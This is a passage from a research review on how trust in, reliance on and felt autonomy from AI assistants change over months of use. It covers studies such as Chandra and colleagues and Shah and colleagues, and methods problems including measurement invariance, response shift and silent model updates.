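In the Microsoft-led *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked people about this directly, following 149 participants for five weeks in the summer of 2024. They assigned 89 of the participants an assistant (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) and asked them to talk to it for at least ten minutes a day about personal struggles, stress or social situations. The other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The researchers balanced the groups on gender, mental health and previous AI use. About a quarter of the participants dropped out.

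Attachment to AI increased by 33 percentage points more in the active group than in the other group. This figure is an average of each person's percentage change, so small increases from low starting scores can make it large. A move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a rise of 100 per cent, while a move from 4 to 5 counts as 25 per cent. The margin of error was also wide, from 2 to 64 percentage points. On average, participants still disagreed with the statement that they felt attached to their assistant.

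Dependence, measured by symptoms such as excessive use and feeling bad without AI, did not rise any faster in the active group. The difference was −0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A person can therefore become fond of an assistant without developing these symptoms, at least within five weeks.

In the final survey, people rated the statement "I developed negative self-perception and loss of autonomy due to my AI use" on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement. The averages were 1.16 in the active group and 1.25 in the other, so almost nobody felt that they had lost autonomy. But the statement combines two claims, and people may not notice their decisions moving towards the assistant's suggestions. Chandra and colleagues asked the question only at the end, so they couldn't measure a change.

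Another item in the final survey was about relying on AI for decisions and advice on important aspects of life. On a five-point scale, the active group averaged 2.74 and the other group about 2.35. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small. The data are compatible with both no difference and a difference of about 0.8 points, which would be large. So the study doesn't rule out that daily use changed how much people relied on AI for important decisions.

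People in the comparison group were free to use AI. About three in five had used it less than once a week before the study, but the rest were regular users. The study therefore estimates the effect of using AI more, and for emotional matters in particular, rather than the effect of using it at all.

### Does trust grow with experience?

Programmers can check an assistant's code by running it, so they get faster feedback than people who ask an assistant about relationships. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, studied 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code. The students attended an 80-minute lecture with demonstrations and a short exercise, then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a large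 existing program. They filled in a six-item trust questionnaire before the lecture, after it and at the end of the project. The study had no comparison group, and the paper covers only students who completed all three questionnaires.

Shah and colleagues also asked students whether their trust had changed.

| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
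| During the ten-day project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

The second row covers changes since the start of the project, which came after the lecture. Over a third of the students lost trust in Copilot during the project, but some of them had gained trust in the lecture, so they may not all have ended up trusting it less than before the lecture.

On the questionnaire, average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 and then to 3.15 on a five-point scale, but neither change was statistically significant. Most students' trust changed during the project, but 28 gained trust and 26 lost it, so the average hardly moved. The paper's summary that trust increased on average is therefore compatible with many students reporting a loss.

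The students' reasons suggest that experience made their trust more specific. Of those who lost trust, 54 per cent mentioned incorrect code, and the same share said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do what it can't. Yet the group agreed more after the project with the statement that Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's. Both views make sense if Copilot did some parts of the task very well and failed at others.

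This may reflect better calibration, but that can't be confirmed from the study, because it didn't compare each student's trust with how often Copilot was right. The lecturer had also deliberately shown the class some of Copilot's mistakes. People who start using an assistant on their own don't get that warning, so their trust may develop differently. Ruth, for example, might take months to come across the kinds of error the students saw within an hour.

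### What do the longer studies add?

Four projects followed AI users for about six months or more and measured trust, confidence or reliance. (The two year-long follow-ups described earlier, of Character.AI users and of people from a five-week experiment, were mainly about companionship and problematic use.)

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* comes closest to testing decisions, since it compared people's confidence with the correctness of their answers. It surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, with some people leaving and others joining between them. The study had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests.

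The share of people using AI daily rose from 52 per cent (11 of 21) to 96 per cent (22 of 23). Since the group's membership changed, this could mean that people used AI more or that heavy users joined. The survey also contained four mathematical problems, ranging from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 95.2 to 81.0, 66.7 and 47.8 per cent as the problems got harder. These percentages seem to mix different waves, since the first two fit 20 and 17 people out of 21, while the last fits 11 out of 23.

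On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who got it right. The two figures may describe different people, so the gap isn't clear evidence of serious overconfidence. Only respondents who had used ChatGPT on a problem were asked whether they believed the solution, whereas accuracy was based on the answers that respondents submitted. The study's questions are a useful model, but its results don't show that anyone's judgement changed over six months.

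Du and Yu followed the same students for nine months. They found a link between falling confidence and later reliance on AI. Students who generally relied more on AI also tended to be less confident, though that estimate was imprecise.

By contrast, the 14-day diary study in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* found that design students who used AI more tended to have higher self-efficacy (a correlation of 0.32). The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Du and Yu measured reliance on AI and confidence in writing without it. The design study measured use of AI, and students may have had AI-assisted work in mind when they rated their ability to learn design. Heavy users can be confident in what they can do with AI and still doubt what they can do without it.

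The longest of the four projects lasted 18 months. *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed Chinese university students every six months from June 2024 to December 2025. The questionnaire covered 12 topics, including trust, perceived usefulness, usage habits and academic dependence on AI. Of the 600 students who received it, 524 (87 per cent) gave valid answers in all four waves.

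Zhang questioned the same students every time, so changes in the averages can't be due to new students joining the sample. But over 18 months, students also move on to harder courses, and their classmates and teachers adopt AI too. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate these influences from the effects of a student's own use. It also tests whether some attitudes could link others, for example whether habits might connect usefulness with dependence. Such a model can fit the data well even if it has the order of cause and effect wrong.

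The most promising data for this report's question come from a US panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen. According to Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, participants answered questions about their favourite AI six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. The number of participants fell from 1,007 to 434, a loss of 57 per cent. In each survey, they rated how much they trusted the AI, how useful and how creepy they found it, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions. In the last survey, they also reported how many tasks AI had done for them and how they thought it had affected their skills.

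Ehrhardt's planned analysis compares each person with their own average. It tests whether someone who finds the AI creepier than usual trusts it less two months later, and whether a change in trust leads to a change in what they delegate. It also tests whether a loss of trust has a bigger effect than an equal gain. Most studies compare people who trust AI with people who don't, so this analysis would fill a gap. The conference abstract describes these tests but gives no results.

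The panel also measured cognitive self-esteem, which is how people rate their own ability to think, remember and know where to find information. *Communicative AI as Extended Mind* (Utz) examines whether it differs between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as a social partner. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *database api reference* reports an internal consistency of 0.84 to 0.86 in all six waves for the part about knowing where to find information. That is good for a questionnaire, and researchers could use it to track whether people's opinion of their own minds changes as they delegate more, though not whether that opinion is accurate. People who have a chatbot at hand have good reason to rate themselves higher at finding information, even if they remember less.

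### Which outcomes have these studies measured?

None of these studies tested how well people decide without the assistant after a period of use. The removal experiments did test unaided performance, but most were much shorter. Only one study measured how autonomous people felt, using a single question in its final survey that asked about two things at once.

In the table, a dash means that the outcome is not among the study's main measures.

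| Study | Length | Trust | Felt autonomy | Confidence | Unaided decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Perceived competence only | – | General self-efficacy | – |
| Shah and colleagues | Lecture and 10 days | Three times | – | – | – |
| *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* | 14 teaching days | – | – | Self-efficacy in design | – |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 3 weeks | At the start | – | Certainty after each session | – |
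| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | – | – | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues (same trial as Fang and others) | 4 weeks | Yes | – | – | – |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | Part of an empathy scale | One question, at the end | – | – |
| *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* | 6 months | Perceived reliability | – | In answers to set problems | – |
| Du and Yu | 9 months | – | – | In writing without AI | – |
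| US panel (Ehrhardt; Utz) | About 10 months | Six times | – | Cognitive self-esteem | – |
| Zhang | 18 months | Four times | – | – | – |

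## Why are scores taken months apart hard to compare?

A person's answer to the same question can change over several months because she has changed, because she now understands the question differently, or because a new model has replaced the one she was rating. Most of the longer studies repeated the same questions at intervals and attributed any change in the answers to a change in the respondents.

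### When the question moves and the trust does not

Analysts usually treat the answer to a questionnaire item as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here the trait is Ruth's trust in the assistant, in units above or below the average user's trust in January. The loading is how many points her answer rises when her trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trust equals the January average, and the error is everything else that affects her answer, such as a misclick.

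Suppose the item "The assistant is reliable" has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8. Ruth's trust is one unit above average, so apart from error she answers 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 4.8. In spring the provider ends the assistant's frequent outages. Users now call the assistant more reliable, although they trust its advice no more than before, so the intercept rises to 4.6. Ruth's trust hasn't changed, but in June she answers 5.4. A researcher who still assumes an intercept of 4 will estimate her trust at (5.4 − 4) / 0.8, or 1.75 units, and report a large increase.

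Measurement invariance rules out the possibility that scores changed because people came to interpret the questions differently. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* (Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque, 2026) describes it as a series of levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must stay the same over time | What researchers can then compare |
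|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | No scores yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How trust relates to other things, such as use |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trust |

A fourth level also requires the errors to vary equally each time, but comparing averages doesn't require this. To test a level, researchers fit the model with and without the new requirement. If adding it lowers the CFI, a measure of fit, by more than about 0.01, they usually conclude the level does not hold.

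Some questionnaires fail these tests. For the scale in *User perceptions of individually-tailored health information in digital apps*, requiring equal loadings did little harm to the model's fit, but requiring equal intercepts (the scalar step) lowered the CFI from 0.90 to 0.85. Results can also differ between settings. Van de Velde and colleagues surveyed 237 Flemish teachers three times, two months apart, and their scales for stress, exhaustion and mood all passed. They also cite an Italian study in which a burnout questionnaire failed the scalar step among hospital staff over 16 months. Researchers can still use a scale that fails only this step. *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Intrinsic Motivation, Grade Motivation and Prosocial Behavior* analysed only how the traits were related and did not interpret the change in averages.

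*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on TILLMI, the trust index for language models, which 770 Italian adults filled in before each of four weekly conversations with an AI model. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.010, just within the tolerance, and the paper concludes that the scores are comparable. This is weak evidence, because the statistical model fitted poorly even without any equality requirements (CFI 0.891, RMSEA 0.110). The sample also included 69 people who had never heard of language models when they signed up. The paper excluded them from its first check of the scale, on the grounds that they could not yet have an attitude to an unknown technology, but kept them in the test over time.

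If the intercepts of only some items have changed, researchers can let those intercepts differ over time and rely on the other items. Van de Velde and colleagues cite simulations in which this works as long as at least two items per construct stay the same. With the three-item S-TIAS, it would therefore work only if no more than one item had changed.

Invariance tests can reveal an item that has moved relative to the others, such as "reliable" after the outages ended. But if the intercepts of all the items rise together, in proportion to their loadings, the tests miss the change because the data look exactly as they would if trust had risen.

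### When "reliable" comes to mean something else

Scores on all the items could move together if a person's standards change, which health researchers call response shift. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and others coined the term in 1979, after a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme was beneficial. Howard and his colleagues suggested that participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic.

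*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the standard definition of response shift, which covers three kinds of change. In recalibration, a person's standard changes. In January Ruth might call an assistant reliable if it is right 90% of the time, and by June she might expect 99%. In reprioritization, the parts of a concept change in importance, as when a news story about leaked chats makes privacy matter more to her trust in the assistant. In reconceptualization, the concept itself changes. In January Ruth might think being "in control" means writing her own letters, and by June she might think it means being able to reject the assistant's drafts.

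Such changes can be large. In an example from *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, a patient rates his pain at 8 before treatment and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he says the 8 should have been a 6, so his improvement shrinks from three points to one. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview-based studies, found that patients often set their standards by comparing themselves with their own earlier health or with people who are worse off. Ruth could likewise compare her assistant with last year's version, or with the one her sister uses.

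Response shift is sometimes useful information rather than an error to remove. If Ruth has become stricter about "reliable" because she has learned how assistants fail, researchers studying extended use should want to know that, but they have to distinguish her stricter standard from a loss of trust.

### Asking about the past, or about someone else

One remedy is the retrospective baseline rating, or "then-test". In June, Ruth rates her current trust in the assistant and also rates how much she trusted it in January. Suppose she rated her trust 5 in both months, but in June she looks back and rates her January trust 3. By her June standard, her trust has risen by two points, but her score stayed at 5 because she had become stricter.

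This works only if she remembers January accurately and applies the same standard to both June ratings. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) checked these assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered. The patients' standards differed more often between the retrospective and current ratings (83 cases) than between the original and current ratings (70 cases), when they should have differed less often. Only 60 of 162 retrospective answers referred to the same period as in the first interview and described the patient's health similarly. One man gave as his retrospective rating the same score he had just given for the present.

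In medical education, *Assessment of two different types of bias* found that students' retrospective ratings were only slightly lower than their true baseline ratings, with an effect size below 0.2. A bias that small matters little when a course teaches students a lot, but it matters more in research on assistants, where the effects can also be small. The sycophancy trial, for example, found effects of about 0.2. People also tend to rate the past to fit their beliefs about change. If Ruth assumes that six months with an assistant must have taught her something, she may rate her January self too low.

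Another remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented case that people rate on the same scale they use for their own. A vignette might describe Tom, whose assistant gets 19 out of 20 tax deadlines right and warns him when it is unsure. If Ruth rates Tom's assistant at 6 for reliability in January and 4 in June, her standard has probably become stricter, because the description hasn't changed.

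Vignettes work only if people judge Tom's assistant by the same standard as their own and understand the description the same way each time. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among older adults in eight countries and found that neither held between countries. For AI, the second assumption could also fail over time because the technology changes. A phrase like "remembers your earlier conversations" may suggest a different product in June than it did earlier.

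In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (2020), Topp, Heesen and colleagues asked 100 patients to rate 16 vignettes twice, three to six months apart. Agreement between the two ratings of each vignette ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. For 13 of the 16 vignettes, the average rating did not change significantly, so most of the variation seems to have been noise. Adjusting one person's score by their vignette ratings would probably make it less accurate. But noise largely averages out over several hundred people, so vignettes might still show whether a group has become stricter in its ratings.

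Questions that leave less room for interpretation also help. "Out of ten tax deadlines, how many would it get right?" has a more stable meaning than "Is it reliable?", and researchers can compare the answer with the assistant's real record. Such questions can't replace a trust scale, because they cover only one part of trust.

### How large a change can one person show?

Even if a question keeps its meaning, a person's score varies from one week to the next. *Structural and Psychometric Properties of Neck Pain Questionnaires Through Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* gives the usual formulas for separating this variation from a real change:

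standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − retest reliability)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The √2 allows for error in both scores, and the 1.96 again keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that trust scores on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a retest reliability of 0.85. The standard error is then 1.2 × √0.15, or 0.46 points, and the smallest detectable change is about 1.3 points. If Ruth's score falls from 5 to 4, a researcher can't be confident that her trust has fallen.

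A reliability of 0.85 may be too high. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two for a 13-item scale of how critically people use AI. With the same standard deviation, the smallest detectable change would then be 1.8 or 2.0 points, respectively. Averaging several scores makes smaller changes detectable. If Ruth answered four times in January and four times in June, and the errors were independent, a change of about 0.65 points would be detectable at a reliability of 0.85.

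A study can detect much smaller changes in a group's average than in one person's score. *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale and PROMIS® Ability to Participate* divides the figure for one person by the square root of the number of people, which gives 0.09 points for 200 users. An average fall of 0.2 points across those users would therefore exceed measurement error, although the same fall in one person would be too small to detect. This calculation leaves out real differences in how much people change, so a study needs more people than the calculation suggests.

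Counting the users whose scores fell sharply can help distinguish a small effect on everyone from a serious effect on a few. With bell-shaped errors, about 5 of the 200 users would show a fall of more than 1.3 points even if nobody had changed. About 10 would if everyone had lost 0.2 points, and about 22 would if 20 users had lost two points and the rest nothing. A large fall doesn't reliably identify a user who changed, because about 4 or 5 of those 22 would not have changed.

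A larger sample reduces noise but doesn't correct for changes in how people interpret the questions. If six months of use make people stricter about what counts as "reliable", and everyone's rating drops by 0.2 points as a result, a survey of 10,000 people will still be off by 0.2 points, however precise its estimate. A comparison group corrects for this only if its standards change by the same amount, which is doubtful if its members have no assistant to learn from.

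Some errors cancel out when a researcher subtracts one score from another. Cernat and Oberski (2023), in *Estimating Measurement Error in Longitudinal Data Using the Longitudinal MultiTrait MultiError Approach*, studied three waves of a British panel survey. They found that the error from people giving socially desirable answers was very stable, so it should largely cancel, but the error from the method of asking was less stable, so less of it should cancel.

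### The assistant changes during the study

Trust scores taken months apart are hard to compare because the AI model has probably changed between ratings, whereas someone who rates her trust in her doctor in January and June is usually rating the same doctor. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app, so people opened the same app and got a different model (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). If that pace continued, a six-month study would span about 15 releases.

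If Ruth's trust rises after an upgrade, she may have become more trusting, or she may have correctly noticed that the assistant has improved. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure the assistant's accuracy whenever they measure her trust.

An assistant may change between measurements without its users knowing. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days through their consumer apps. Three services changed with little or no trace in the interface. The confidence of Mistral's chatbot fell by about one point on a five-point scale on the day a menu option was renamed. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgments on five days in September, then returned to normal. Its answers about its own knowledge cutoff stayed the same throughout, so asking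 the model about itself would not have revealed the change.

Testing a model through its developer interface, as many researchers do, can miss changes in the version people use on the web. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far Grok 4 endorsed a pseudo-scientific text. On the web, its average score rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, with no documented update. Through the developer interface, the average was about 25 both times.

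Many people also use more than one assistant, so an item about "the AI" may refer to different products at different times. Suppose Ruth trusts one assistant at 5 and another at 3, and her answer is an average weighted by how much she uses each. In January she uses the first for 80 per cent of her questions and answers 4.6. By June its share is 30 per cent and she answers 3.6. Her score has fallen by a point although her trust in each assistant hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by asking about each product separately, by name. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) gave people who already had AI companions an additional, standard chatbot for four weeks, and used their ratings of their own companions to predict their ratings of the chatbot.

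Memory features make scores even harder to compare, because two people with the same model no longer have the same assistant. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, one group's chatbot received a new summary of each person's earlier conversations every day, so by the last session each participant in that group had a different version. Over six months the differences could become large, and they depend partly on the user. If Ruth often corrects her assistant, it may become more cautious with her, and she may then trust it more.

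### Freeze the model or record its changes?

Researchers can keep the assistant constant by giving every participant the same version throughout the study. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a researcher with enough computing power can run a known version of such a model, whereas a company can retire a closed one. Even open models can become unavailable if researchers rely on a hosting service. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested models on a commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models the study names.

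A frozen model becomes outdated. Unless it can search the web, a model fixed in January won't know in June about a tax rule that changed in April. Participants may take their serious questions to newer products, and the study would then measure how people treat an assistant they no longer rely on. They may also rate the frozen model lower, even though it hasn't changed, because they now compare it with better ones.

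The alternative is to let people use current products, record the version at every conversation, and include it in the analysis:

score = person's usual level + month + model version + error

This works only if people change versions at different times. If everyone gets the new model on the same day, its effect can't be separated from anything else that happened then. Staggered rollouts also help. Mistral, for example, moved its users to the new system in phases from 14 September.

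An app's version number is not enough to identify the model people used, because the model can change without an announcement or a new version of the app. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked reviews of Character.AI to the app version available when people posted them, so it could have missed such changes. A better record would include every answer to a fixed set of questions that researchers put to each product daily. They should ask each question at least twice, because a model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed. In Sarkar's tests, 72 per cent of the combinations of prompt and model did not give fully matching results when the same request was repeated.

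Freezing the model suits a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot that gives hints teaches people more than one that gives answers. Recording model versions seems better for studying the effect of months of ordinary use, since that use includes frequent updates. A study with enough money could also randomly assign some participants to a frozen model. If their scores changed as much as everyone else's, updates would be an unlikely explanation for the change.

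### New toys, missing people and too many questions

Some changes in scores reflect only the excitement of a new tool. Suppose Ruth's trust is 4 when she starts in January, 5 in February, and 4.3 from April onwards. Comparing January with June shows a rise, but comparing February with June shows a fall. Researchers need at least three or four measurements to see the curve, and those interested in lasting effects might ignore the first month. With AI, though, each major release may bring back some of the novelty.

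Selective dropout can also hide a change. In the study by Carrillo and colleagues, 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four weeks. If people leave because their trust has fallen, those who stay will look more stable than users in general, even when researchers compare each person only with her own earlier scores. Researchers should keep surveying participants who stop using the assistant and ask them why. They can also offer a very short final survey to people who have left the study.

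Finally, asking about trust may change it. McGrath and colleagues warn in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* that a 12-item scale "interrupts and may influence" people's interaction with AI, which is one reason they made a shorter one. If Ruth has to rate every week whether her assistant is deceptive, she may start checking its answers, and her reliance on it will differ from an ordinary user's.

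Researchers can measure this by randomly varying how often they ask. One group could fill in the trust scale every month, and another only in June:

effect of asking = June average with monthly questions − June average without them

A difference between the groups would show how much the questions had changed people's answers. Researchers could also compare behaviour, such as how often people follow wrong advice in a test. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.2, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about a third of a point caused by asking the questions. A smaller shift could go unnoticed and still be as large as the change in trust that the researchers hoped to measure.
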